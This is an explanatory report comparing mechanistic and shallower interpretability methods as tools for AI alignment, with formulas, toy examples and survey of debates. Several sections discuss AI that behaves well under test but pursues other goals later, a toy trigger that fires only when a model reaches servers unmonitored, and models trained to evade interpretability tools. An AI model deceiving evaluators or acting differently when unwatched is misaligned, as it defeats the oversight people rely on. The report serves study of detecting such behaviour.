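# Mechanistic and Shallower Interpretability Methods Compared as Alignment Research

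## What the two kinds of method do

Interpretability research tries to explain what a neural network is doing. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers in the network until its outputs are good, but people who read those numbers learn almost nothing about why the network gave one answer rather than another. This worries AI alignment researchers, who want AI systems to pursue what people intend, because a network can give good answers in testing while working internally in a way that would produce bad answers in other situations.

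Interpretability methods fall roughly into two groups. Researchers use mechanistic methods to work out what particular parts of a network compute, and they test their conclusions by changing those parts. Shallower methods link inputs, internal states or written reasoning to outputs or labels, without explaining the steps between. "Shallower" describes how much of the computation the explanation covers, and a shallower method may still be more useful. Many alignment researchers have judged mechanistic methods more valuable because they expect them to be more principled, more robust and better at predicting behaviour in new situations. That expectation can be tested, but understanding the tests requires knowing what each method measures.

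### Inside a language model

A language model takes text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. The blog post *interpreting GPT* (nostalgebraist, 2020) describes how the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-2 does this. The model turns each input token into a list of 1,600 numbers, modifies that list in 48 layers, and then multiplies the result by a matrix to get a score, called a logit, for each of the 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary. A function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities.

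The list of numbers at a given layer is an activation, written h. Each layer adds something to what it receives, which Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, write as

hₗ₊₁ = hₗ + Fₗ(hₗ)

where Fₗ is the contribution of layer l. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, F has two components. Attention heads move information between token positions. Multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), which consist of simple units called neurons, work on each position separately. A head computes softmax(QKᵀ/√dₖ)V, where Q, K and V are three linear transformations of its input and dₖ is the size of the K vectors. The softmax part gives the share that each position draws from each earlier position, and V holds what it draws.

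The numbers in all these matrices are the weights. Training sets them, and they then stay the same for every prompt, while the activations change with each prompt. A white-box method uses weights, activations or gradients (rates of change that the same software computes during training). A black-box method uses only the model's input and output.

### Shallower methods

The oldest of the shallower methods in wide use is gradient saliency, from image recognition. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, start from a linear classifier, where the score for a class is w·x + b and the size of each weight shows how much the corresponding pixel matters. A deep network is not linear, but close to any one image x a linear function approximates it, with

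w = ∂f/∂x

as its weights. One backward pass through the network computes this derivative for every pixel, and plotting the magnitudes gives a saliency map: bright where a small change to the pixel would move the score most.

A derivative describes only the immediate neighbourhood of the input, and this causes trouble. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a network with a single input, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Between x = 0 and x = 2 the output rises from 0 to 1, yet at x = 2 the function is flat, so the gradient gives the only input there is no credit at all. Their remedy, integrated gradients, picks a neutral baseline x′ (a black image, say) and adds up the gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

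IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so its average is ½. Multiplying that by the distance of 2 gives a credit of 1, which equals the change in output. The credits always sum to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues also require that two networks with equal outputs on all inputs receive equal attributions, whatever their internals. This requirement is sensible for dividing credit among inputs, but it means that integrated gradients cannot distinguish two networks that compute the same outputs in different ways.

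SHAP borrows its rule from game theory, where the Shapley value divides a payoff fairly among cooperating players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the M inputs as players and the model's output as the payoff. The credit of input i is

φᵢ = Σₛ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

The sum runs over every subset S of the other inputs, and f(S) is the expected output when only the inputs in S are known. The result is the average change in the prediction when input i is revealed, taken over all possible orders of revealing the inputs one at a time. Lundberg and Lee show that, among explanations that add up one credit per input, only this rule satisfies three conditions: the credits sum to the output, absent inputs get no credit, and an input never loses credit when its contribution grows. Exact computation is slow, since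 twenty inputs already have about a million subsets, so in practice people approximate.

Integrated gradients and SHAP can disagree even on a simple function. One example is a function that returns the smaller of its two inputs, evaluated at (1, 3) with a baseline of (0, 0). Integrated gradients credit the first input with the whole output of 1, because that input limits the result. The Shapley rule behind SHAP gives each input ½, because the output stays at 0 unless both inputs change from the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues, who use this example, concede that preferring one answer is somewhat subjective.

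Other shallower methods work on activations. A linear probe is a small classifier that reads a property from h:

p = σ(w·h + b)

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. To build a probe for truthfulness, a researcher collects statements labelled true or false, runs them through the model, records the activations at one layer, and fits w and b so that p comes out high for the true ones. The model itself does not change. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the idea and found that classes became steadily easier to separate in this way at deeper layers. What a good probe establishes is that the information is present. Whether the model uses it is another matter, and even the claim of presence needs careful controls: Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, recall early probing methods that appeared to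 extract more from random vectors than from trained ones.

A steering vector changes behaviour instead of reading a label. In its commonest form it is a difference of means:

v = (average h on prompts that show the trait) − (average h on prompts that do not)

During a later run, the researcher replaces h at that layer with h + αv, where α sets the strength and a negative α pushes the other way. Computing v takes two sets of prompts and an average, with no training and no explanation of why the direction works. The idea comes from word vectors, the lists of numbers that earlier language software used to represent single words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result near the vector for "queen".

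The logit lens exploits the fact that layers only add to h. If the final layer's activation turns into token scores when multiplied by the output matrix U, one can try the same multiplication early:

LogitLens(hₗ) = LayerNorm(hₗ) · U

LayerNorm is a standard rescaling step. The formula treats all later layers as contributing nothing. nostalgebraist found that on GPT-2 the results often look like a guess being revised. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", the top guess in the middle layers is "oreceptor", which later gives way to the correct "oregressive". The post presents the lens as showing only some of what is in the activations, and on other models it shows less. For BLOOM and OPT 125M, two later language models, Belrose and colleagues found that in more than half the layers the lens often just returned the input token. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives as one reason that early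 layers may hold information such as word position in directions that U does not pick up. Belrose and colleagues therefore trained a correction for each layer, called the tuned lens. It is LogitLens(Aₗhₗ + bₗ), with the matrix Aₗ and the vector bₗ fitted so that the output matches the model's own final prediction as closely as possible.

The simplest method is for a person or another model to read the chain of thought that many models write before they answer. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published by a Google DeepMind team in December 2025, classes this as black-box interpretability, along with the prefill attack, in which the researcher writes the start of the model's reply ("My secret is…") and the model continues it. The chain of thought is easy to understand, but the method doesn't guarantee that it describes the computation behind the answer.

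### Mechanistic methods

To reverse engineer a network, researchers need to break it into parts they can interpret. Single neurons are often unsuitable because many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to unrelated things, such as pictures of cats and pictures of cars. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions in activation space that each represent one recognisable thing. The term "feature" has no settled definition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) consider three in *Toy Models of Superposition* and lean towards "a property to which a large enough network would reliably dedicate a neuron".

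Their explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition: a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions at nearly right angles grows exponentially with n. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated the effect in a network small enough to draw. It squeezes five features x into two numbers and then tries to recover them:

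h = Wx,  x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Training penalises the squared error on each feature, weighted by its importance. When all the features are usually present, the network keeps the two most important at right angles to each other and drops the other three. When each feature is absent 80% of the time, it keeps four, arranged as two opposite pairs. At 90%, it keeps all five, arranged as the points of a pentagon.

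Storing features this way makes them interfere with each other. Neighbouring arrows in a regular pentagon are 72° apart, so if the arrows have length 1, a feature with value 1 also shows up as about 0.31 on each neighbour. A negative b of the same size, followed by the ReLU, removes these false readings but cuts the true one to 0.69. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, describes the same tradeoff in general terms, with the nonlinear step suppressing interference but shrinking the real values. The tradeoff is worthwhile only when features are rare, because two neighbours present together would distort each other's values. Elhage and colleagues warned that it was very unclear how far the toy results apply to real networks, and researchers still dispute how much superposition accounts for in large models. Some features are also not single directions. *Mechanistic Interpretability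 for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) reports work in which a language model arranged the days of the week in a circle and used the circle to do arithmetic on them.

If features overlap, somebody has to pull them apart. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

h ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ, with fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ·h + cᵢ)

Each dᵢ is a dictionary direction, fᵢ is how strongly that feature is active, and eᵢ and cᵢ are learned numbers that detect it. For an activation of 1,600 numbers the dictionary might hold 16,000 directions, with a few dozen active at a time. Training minimises a loss with two parts:

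‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ |fᵢ|

where ĥ is the rewritten activation. The first part punishes inaccuracy and the second punishes using many features, with λ setting the balance. A large λ gives short descriptions that lose detail, and a small one gives accurate descriptions that are hard to read. Nobody tells the SAE what to look for. A researcher, or more often a language model, names each feature afterwards by looking at the texts that activate it most.

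An SAE yields a vocabulary of parts and says nothing of what they do. For that, the standard tool is activation patching. Suppose the prompt is "The capital of France is", and the score is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". On this clean prompt the score is 4. On a corrupted prompt, with a made-up country in place of France, it is 0. The researcher now runs the corrupted prompt again, but overwrites the output of one attention head with the value the head had on the clean prompt, and lets the later layers continue from there. The score comes out at 3. The share of the effect that this head restores is

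(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (3 − 0) / (4 − 0) = 75%

So the head's output carries most of what distinguishes the two prompts, as measured by this score. Other heads may also restore 75%, because a later head can pass on what an earlier one produced, and the shares need not sum to 100%. Patching in the opposite direction, from the corrupted run into the clean one, tests whether the model can do without the head. Either patch can show that the head matters, but neither shows what it computes.

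Patching every part in turn is slow. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once. For each part, it multiplies the difference between the two activations by the gradient of the score with respect to that part. This applies the saliency method to internal parts instead of pixels.

A circuit is a set of parts and connections that together carry out one identifiable computation. The best-known example is the pair of attention heads behind induction, the continuation of a repeated pattern. Given the tokens A B A B A, one head records at each position which token came just before. At the final A, a second head attends to the positions where the recorded token is A. Those positions hold B, so the head raises the score of B. Researchers test a circuit for faithfulness, which is how closely the explanation matches what the network computes. One common test disables everything outside the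 circuit and measures how much of the original performance remains.

Attribution graphs join the search for features to the search for circuits. Researchers first train a relative of the SAE, called a transcoder, which imitates an MLP layer's input-to-output computation with sparse features. For one prompt they then draw every active feature as a node, and give each arrow the strength

(activation of the source feature) × (weight connecting it to the target)

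With the weak arrows removed, the graph shows a path from the prompt through intermediate features to the output. It describes the transcoder's imitation of the model, not the model itself, and extra nodes stand for whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce. To check a path, the researcher suppresses a feature in the original model and sees whether the downstream features and the output change as the graph implies.

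### Three questions that separate them

Shallower methods relate inputs to labels, while mechanistic methods describe internal steps. A saliency map, for example, attributes a label to a patch of an image. The short essay *Why mechanistic?* objects that the map doesn't identify which feature within the patch made the difference.

Interpretability claims can rest on correlation or be tested by intervention. A probe's accuracy is a correlation between activations and labels. In patching, researchers change the network and observe the result.

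The methods also differ in whether the researcher must name the property in advance. A probe for deception can find only deception, whereas an SAE may turn up a feature that nobody thought to look for. In alignment work, this can matter more than the other two differences, since an unwanted trait may be one that nobody has imagined.

| Method | What the claim links | Tested by changing the network's internals? | Property named in advance? |
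|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency, integrated gradients, SHAP | Inputs to an output | No | Only the output to explain |
| Linear probe | Activations to a label | No | Yes |
| Steering vector | Activations to behaviour | Yes | Yes |
| Logit lens | Activations to output tokens | No | No |
| Written reasoning | Text to an answer | No | No |
| SAE | Activations to features | Only if someone then edits a feature | No |
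| Activation patching | Internal parts to an output | Yes | Yes, through the choice of prompts and score |
| Circuit | Internal steps to a task | Yes | Yes, the task |
| Attribution graph | Internal steps to one answer | In follow-up experiments | Only the prompt and output |

The division between mechanistic and shallower methods does not match the division between causal and correlational evidence. Steering intervenes on the network as directly as patching does, but it doesn't explain the steps of the computation. An SAE on its own is as correlational as a probe. Researchers can also add causal evidence to a shallow result by running another experiment. Belrose and colleagues removed the directions on which their tuned lens most depended and found that the model's own output tended to degrade disproportionately too.

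### A disputed word

Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to distance his work from saliency maps and persuade sceptics to take a second look. He has recalled that a senior colleague at Google Brain, who had lost patience with such maps, told him that "all interpretability is bullshit". Some of the maps later failed basic checks. The term first appeared publicly in March 2020, in a series of articles that Olah and others at OpenAI wrote about circuits in image-recognition networks. In 2021, after moving to the AI company Anthropic, members of the group turned to language models and defined the work as reverse engineering, comparable to recovering readable source code from a compiled program.

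This was a departure in computer vision, but Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that in language research it largely continued what an existing community already did. Those researchers had been probing networks since 2016 and had studied single neurons and attention heads, sometimes with causal experiments. The newcomers often came from outside the field, drawn by concern about catastrophic risk from AI, and until mid-2023 they shared most of their work on forums and chat servers that the older community did not read. The word "mechanistic" came to mark membership in the newer community. An influential 2022 guide counted activation patching as mechanistic but excluded the paper it credited with the technique. Jacob Andreas, a language researcher, remarked in 2024 that the difference seemed to be "mainly a distinction of the authors' social network".

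Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four meanings of "mechanistic interpretability": research that finds causal mechanisms inside a network, any research on a network's internals, any work by members of the mechanistic community, and interpretability research as a whole. The strictest version of the first meaning requires a complete causal path from input to output, which would exclude even induction heads because they explain only part of that path. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also define the term narrowly, requiring a mechanistic explanation to be about the model itself, refer to things really present in it, trace causes step by step, and be falsifiable.

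Surveys sort the same tools differently. Bereska and Gavves put probes and the control of behaviour through activations under a separate heading, "concept-based" interpretability. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (Naseem, 2026) lists probes, the logit lens, steering, SAEs and patching together as mechanistic techniques. The Google DeepMind team also uses a broad definition, which covers any use of a model's internals to understand or explain its behaviour. It does so partly because the field already calls SAEs mechanistic, although the team thinks they concern representations and not mechanisms. The broad usage still irritates some people. One commenter on the forum post *What did "scheming" and "mech interp" mean pre-2023?*, which traces how the usage changed, calls it perverse to apply the word to linear probes that have nothing to do with mechanisms.

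From here on, this report uses "mechanistic" in close to its original sense, for methods that identify which internal parts of a network compute what and test the claim by changing those parts. Probes, steering vectors and the logit lens count as shallower, although they are white-box methods and many researchers would call them mechanistic. SAEs don't strictly meet this definition, but the report counts them as mechanistic tools because circuits and attribution graphs build on the kind of features they supply.

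## The arguments for preferring mechanistic methods, and the objections

Much of the case for mechanistic methods was made between 2019 and 2023, when there was little evidence to test it. An early version appears in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* (2019), which the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger wrote after long exchanges with Olah. On this view, interpretability gives developers a "mulligan", or free second try. They can examine what an AI system learned before releasing it, and if it learned the wrong thing, they can discard it and train another.

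Neel Nanda, who went on to lead Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, collected 19 reasons to do interpretability research in *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* (2022). They include better human feedback, better regulation, forecasts of sudden jumps in ability, and evidence that might persuade sceptics. A small discussion group that scored the list gave the highest score to the most general reason, which is that looking inside models speeds up other alignment research. Most of the 19 are reasons to study a model's internals by any method that works; a linear probe, for example, can also help a regulator. Four arguments, however, give some reason to study the mechanism itself, and someone can accept one without accepting the others.

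### Good behaviour during tests

The best-known argument for mechanistic methods is that test outputs may not expose a model that behaves well because someone is testing it. Suppose one model has the goals its developers intended, while a second has other goals but understands the tests well enough to pass them. Both produce the same outputs on the tests, so researchers have to look inside the models to tell them apart.

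Olah's *Interpretability* (2021), a call for research proposals, describes the extreme case as a "treacherous turn": the model behaves well during training and pursues different goals once it knows that training is over. In *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations* (2023), Hubinger explains why this is a bigger problem for testing alignment than for testing ability. If a model hides an ability, developers can fine-tune it on the task, and training pushes it to do better because holding back scores badly. But a model that pretends to be aligned already scores well, so training has nothing to correct. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compares questioning a model about deceit with asking people whether they are terrorists, and writes that the answers may be informative but are obviously unreliable.

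As it stands, this argument supports white-box methods in general, including probes. To favor mechanistic methods in particular, it needs a further premise, for instance that simple internal readings also mislead. In 2023, Hubinger wanted standards that test how well developers understand their models, but he said explicitly that mechanistic interpretability should be only one way of meeting them, so he didn't take this further step.

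Nanda used to hold the argument and now rejects its strong form. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), he calls it an "isolated demand for rigor" because its supporters hold black-box tests to a strict standard that they don't apply to interpretability. Finding a deception circuit is informative, but superposition and the errors of current tools leave gaps, so a researcher who finds none may have missed it. Nanda asks whether a person would have to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of the model to be sure. He thinks neither kind of method will give highly reliable safeguards against superintelligence, where "highly reliable" means something like a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe.

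One commenter on his post suggested a way around this. If researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only the part they understood and leave out the rest, including any deception in it. Another commenter doubted this, pointing out that the best explanations so far account for perhaps 20–50% of the tiny parts of a model they address. A third noted that an SAE's reconstruction can carry information in the exact strengths of its features, and nobody has interpreted those strengths.

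A better reply is that companies train a model's outputs heavily, towards the manner of a friendly assistant, but normally give it no feedback on how it represents things internally. Nanda made this point himself in 2022, writing that if sophisticated aliens were reading his mind, he would have no clue how to think deceptive thoughts that their tools would miss. This advantage may disappear if companies train models against the tools. Hubinger's *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* (2022) distinguishes inspecting a finished model from rewarding a model for being transparent during training, and people in Nanda's discussion group disagreed about the second use. Some wanted to use the tools to steer training away from deceptive models before any became skilled at deception, while Nanda expected the training pressure to break the tools.

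His objection rules out a guarantee, but he accepts that evidence from inside a model is useful alongside evidence about its outputs, because the two can fail for different reasons. However, this supports using probes as much as it supports using circuits.

### Inputs that nobody tried

A test covers only the inputs that someone ran, but the weights determine the model's output on every input. Someone who could read the model's rule from its weights could therefore predict the output on a new input without running it. Olah compares this with ordinary software, where testing catches the problems that people anticipate, and code review catches others only because programmers can read code. Amodei applies the idea to jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its restrictions. He argues that people can now discover a jailbreak only by trying it, but that developers might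 be able to block jailbreaks systematically if they could see the model's internals clearly enough.

A single unit shows the argument at its strongest. It computes

u = ReLU(a + b − 1.5)

where a is 1 if the model can reach a company's servers and b is 1 if nobody is monitoring it. Otherwise each is 0. The developers' tests never combine the two.

| a | b | a + b − 1.5 | Output u | Gradients for a and b | Tested? |
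|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1.5 | 0 | 0 and 0 | Yes |
| 1 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 and 0 | Yes |
| 0 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 and 0 | Yes |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 and 1 | No |

On the three tested inputs, the unit's outputs and gradients are the same as those of a unit that is permanently off. The gradients are zero because ReLU is flat below zero, and integrated gradients from a baseline of (0, 0) also gives zero. A probe trained on u receives only a constant. But anyone who looks at the weights (1 and 1, with an offset of −1.5) can see that the sum reaches 0.5 when a and b are both 1.

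SHAP is an exception. A common version fills in an unknown input with values from other test cases, so to explain (1, 0) it sometimes uses b = 1 and produces the untested combination. If the three tests are equally common, a gets a credit of 1/12 and b gets −1/12. These credits are small but not zero, and SHAP detects the trigger here only because it runs the missing test.

A tester could do the same by trying the fourth input. Trying every input stops being practical when a trigger has many parts. A unit computing ReLU(x₁ + … + x₄₀ − 39.5) on binary inputs fires on one combination in about 1.1 trillion, but reading the unit takes only 41 numbers, its 40 weights and its bias. Hubinger worries about triggers that testers cannot produce at all, which he calls RSA-2048-style problems. RSA-2048 is a published number that nobody has publicly factored, and a model could behave well until it came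 across the factors.

### What a missing part costs

Real cases are much less convenient than this example, which has one unit, inputs with known meanings and complete access to the computation. In a large network, the unit is one of millions, and a later unit may cancel its effect on the output. The meanings are often unclear as well. Olah imagines an auditor who finds that a "female" neuron excites a "nurse" neuron and inhibits a "doctor" neuron, which looks like bias. If the auditor instead finds a "wheel/female/tree" neuron exciting a "car/nurse/waterfall" neuron, it is hard to know what to conclude.

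Incomplete access does the most damage. Suppose the researcher's tool misses the connection from b. The unit then appears to compute ReLU(a − 1.5). Since a is at most 1, this is always zero, so the researcher wrongly concludes that the unit can never fire, despite being right about a and the offset.

An incomplete account of a network can be enough to show that some input causes a behavior, because the researcher needs to find only one path through the network and can confirm it by running the input. Showing that no input causes the behavior requires an account of every path. Safety often calls for claims of this second kind, such as that a model will never lie. Olah suggests in *Interpretability Dreams* (2023) that researchers might be able to check such a claim by going through a complete set of features, though he calls the idea vague and highly speculative. The field has long aimed for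 completeness, and *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* defines it by the aim of specifying a network's whole computation, perhaps as explicitly as pseudocode. Amodei reports that Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but he thought that even a small model might hold a billion concepts or more, in which case the share found would be at most about 3%.

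When most of a model's mechanism is still unexplained, mechanistic analysis samples the model's parts much as testing samples its inputs. Both methods can find problems, but neither can establish that there are none. The choice between them then depends on how often each finds a real fault, how many false alarms it raises, and what resources it requires. Searching the parts researchers do understand for evidence of deception is still worthwhile, and Nanda's 2022 list includes it as a fallback in case interpretability proves hard.

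He now seems to think we are in this world. In a 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he said he no longer expects anyone to understand a model so completely that the unexplained part is too small to hide deception. He doesn't expect any other method to offer a guarantee either, and compares such a guarantee to one that a particular person will never betray you. He used to think the field had a low chance of producing an enormous benefit, and now thinks it has a high chance of producing a middling one.

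### Models too complex to explain

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott doubt that an account of a large model could ever be both detailed and readable. Their essay *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) treats such models as complex systems, like the weather, which meteorologists forecast without tracking every molecule. A leading model's weights fill terabytes, and Hendrycks and Hiscott think it unlikely that anyone could reduce its behaviour to a paragraph. If someone could, they argue, the model probably didn't need to be so large. They quote a similar point made in 2018 by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, that if there were simple rules for telling whether a picture contains a pedestrian, the problem would have been solved long ago.

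Their point about edge cases is the most damaging because it directly challenges the claim about untried inputs. A short explanation tends to leave out the long tail of unusual situations, where safety problems often arise. For example, an account of the two-input unit that covered only the typical cases would omit the last row of the table.

Olah had answered part of this objection years earlier. According to Hubinger's 2019 account, he never expected a short explanation, so the comparison between terabytes and a paragraph doesn't apply to his position. He had in mind something like decompiling a program, which might produce code as big as the Linux kernel that people could still read. Engineers do audit programs that no single person can hold in mind. Regularities may also save a lot of work. Olah reports that symmetries, such as the same detector repeated at different angles, can simplify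 circuits in the early layers of image models by as much as a factor of 50.

The scale of this work is still discouraging. In 2021 the largest reverse-engineered circuit had about 50,000 parameters, and researchers had worked out about 30% of the neurons in InceptionV1, an image model understood far better than any other model. Olah also expected models' concepts to become clearer up to roughly human-level ability and then increasingly alien. If he is right, models will be hardest to understand once they surpass human ability, which is when understanding them matters most.

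Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer to work top-down, starting with representation engineering, which reads and edits patterns of activity across many neurons. In practice, this overlaps heavily with probes and steering vectors. But their worry about edge cases applies to it at least as strongly, because a single direction for honesty is a far more compressed description than a circuit. Olah's counterpart to the weather example is the ideal gas law, which works very well until the gas condenses. Predicting where it fails takes a finer-grained theory. The essay also counts the failures of saliency maps against mechanistic interpretability, which is a little unfair because Olah coined the term to distance his work from them.

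### Explanations that can turn out wrong

Researchers can easily find what they expect in a neural network. Olah gives the example of an image model with a detector for dog heads. The preceding layer has separate detectors for snouts, fur and eyes, which together predict a dog head very accurately. A linear probe on that layer will therefore find a "dog detector", although the network doesn't form one until the next layer. The earlier layer does contain the information the probe uses, but it is wrong to say that it contains a dog detector, and a more accurate probe would not correct that error.

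A mechanistic claim can be proved wrong in more ways than a shallower one. If a researcher claims that a particular unit detects dog heads, the weights leading into it should connect it to detectors of things like snouts and fur, and overwriting its activation should change what the model does with dogs. Olah argues that claims about small enough circuits become questions of mathematics, and that people could check broader claims by reducing them to claims about such circuits. In *Interpretability as Alignment*, Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025) likewise class SHAP and similar methods as correlational and circuits and patching as causal, and they value patching because it can refute a hypothesis. They also warn that people can game SHAP so that it credits harmless features when the decision depends on sensitive ones.

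But researchers can test shallower methods by intervention too, for instance by deleting a probe's direction and checking whether the behaviour changes. A bad explanation can also pass an intervention test. Hubinger raises this problem with causal scrubbing, which swaps in activations from other inputs wherever an explanation implies that the swap shouldn't matter, and measures whether the behaviour persists. The explanation that the entire model matters for everything passes automatically, because it leaves nothing to swap.

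The result of activation patching depends on what is patched and from which inputs. In the two-input unit described earlier, copying u from any tested run into any other changes nothing, because u is 0 in all of them, so the claim that the unit does nothing passes the test. But copying b from the run (0, 1) into the run (1, 0) makes the unit fire. Hubinger objects more broadly that a test scored on average over a fixed set of inputs has much the same weakness as a behavioural test, because the worst case may lie outside the set.

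Stricter tests answer some of this. A commenter on Hubinger's post described work at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, on a version of causal scrubbing that penalises larger explanations and lets an adversary restore parts of the model left out of the explanation as unimportant. The explanation fails if restoring those parts has a sizeable effect. Sengupta and colleagues, who favour mechanistic methods, still list confirmation bias and "explanation theater", compelling stories that fail when examined closely, among their hazards. Trust in a circuit should therefore depend on how well it has been tested, and one that nobody has tried hard to disprove deserves little more trust than a probe.

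### Things that nobody thought to label

In his call for proposals, Olah asked for methods that make no assumptions in advance about what a network computes. He worried most about failures nobody had thought to test for, and researchers can't collect labelled examples of those. His evidence was CLIP, an OpenAI model that links images with text. Researchers who examined its neurons found some related to religion, mental health, disability, pregnancy and parental status, when most work on bias was about race and gender. They could also see that the model used some neurons in ways that might be harmful. For example, an "Asian culture" neuron raised the probability of the phrase "I feel pressured".

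That is a real discovery, but it doesn't show that such discoveries require mechanistic methods. A person who reads a thousand transcripts with an open mind doesn't need labels either. Black-box testers can also, as Nanda recommends, question many copies of a model separately and look for inconsistencies, or set traps to get the model to reveal its intentions.

Stephen Casper of MIT makes the more general criticism that the field has neglected useful engineering tests. He thinks a tool should be judged by whether it helps someone find, fix or predict a fault that matters, preferably better than the alternatives do, and not by whether it turns up an intriguing feature or an elegant circuit in a small model. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie goes further in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023), arguing that whatever someone wants to do with interpretability, they could probably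 do better without it, especially if they want to counter deception. He also observes that most mechanistic work doesn't aim to be useful yet.

Defenders of mechanistic methods usually argue that foundations come first. Olah preferred a rigorous understanding of something narrow to a loose understanding of a whole model, and Nanda, in one entry of his list, asks half seriously in what world it would not help to understand how these systems work. This was a fair answer for a young field in 2021, but it gets weaker the longer researchers could run comparisons and don't. A suitable test was already in mind early on. Hubinger's 2019 account describes an "auditing game" in which one researcher secretly alters a network, for example so that it labels any picture containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle, and another has to find the change using only interpretability tools. Adding a second team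 with only shallower tools would turn this into the kind of trial that Casper wants.

These critics work in the field themselves. Casper and Nanda both co-authored *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), and by the end of 2025 Nanda was describing in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* how his own team was moving towards work that it could check against measurable tasks.

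### Principled, robust, generalisable

Advocates often run three virtues together. They are separate claims, and evidence for one may say little about the others.

A principled method derives its explanation from what the network computes. Olah proposes a demanding test, which is to write the weights by hand from the explanation alone and check whether they reproduce the network. He says researchers had roughly managed this for circuits that detect curves. It would count against a method if it explained a network with random weights as convincingly as a trained one, as some saliency methods do, or if two incompatible explanations of the same behaviour passed all the same tests. Researchers have since published formal results on the second possibility.

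A robust method keeps giving correct answers despite a change of dataset, further training or a deliberate attempt at evasion. Hendrycks and Hiscott cite a 2021 case in which researchers collected the sentences that most activated one neuron in the language model BERT and saw a clear pattern. With a different dataset, other kinds of sentence activated the neuron most. To compare methods on robustness, researchers could put a circuit-based detector and a probe under the same pressure, perhaps by training the model to evade both. The claim that mechanistic methods are more robust would gain support if only the probe failed, and lose support if both failed together or the circuit-based detector failed first.

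A generalisable method predicts what happens on new kinds of input or in other models. In a fair test, the researcher writes down a prediction before running the input, and it is scored against the prediction of a rival who has seen only the model's behaviour. The comparison is needed because, as Hubinger points out, a person can predict a model quite well by training a similar one and watching what it does, without gaining any understanding. The method would gain strong support if the researcher used the mechanism to predict a failure that the rival missed, such as the unit firing on (1, 1). It would count against the method if a circuit stopped accounting for the behaviour after a small change in the prompt and the explanation gave no reason to expect this. Hubinger also cautions that success at predicting cases people can test may not carry over to cases they can't.

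Even in the two-input unit, a method can have some of the virtues without the others. Reading the unit's weights is principled and gives the right answer on the untested input. But if further training moves the offset from −1.5 to −0.9, the unit also fires, at 0.1, when only one input is 1, and the old reading is wrong. A probe could stay accurate on new inputs and after retraining without explaining any step of the computation, and it would be the better tool for someone who needs a working alarm.

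## What has been proved about each kind of explanation

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) that SHAP and integrated gradients can give the same explanation for two networks that behave in opposite ways. Mechanistic methods have the reverse problem, because several incompatible explanations of one network can pass the same tests. Theorists have worked on both problems, and also on what guarantees a good mechanistic explanation makes possible.

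### Input attribution

Suppose a bank scores loan applications with a model f. An applicant with features x wants to know whether a slightly higher income, by at most δ, would raise the score if the other features stayed fixed. The applicant sees only the credit that an attribution method assigns to each feature.

The theorem covers every method that is complete, so that its credits sum to the change in output from the baseline, and also linear. Linearity means that when f is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the credit that its own function would give it. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. Now let the applicant use any rule at all to decide from the credits whether the score rises or falls. Let p be the rule's chance of being right when the score rises and q its chance when the score falls, each for the model on which the rule does worst. Then

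p + q ≤ 1

Tossing a coin already achieves p = q = ½, so no rule based on the credits has a better worst case than guessing.

An example with a single feature shows why. Let x = 0 and the baseline be 2. Model A outputs the feature's value up to 1 and then drops steeply, reaching −3 at 2. Model B outputs minus the feature's value up to 1 and then drops less steeply, also reaching −3 at 2. Both output 0 at x, so completeness fixes the credit at 0 − (−3) = 3 for both. But a small increase in the feature from x raises A's output and lowers B's. In the general proof, Bilodeau and colleagues likewise keep the model unchanged near x and alter it further away, where the baseline lies, to give the credit any value they choose.

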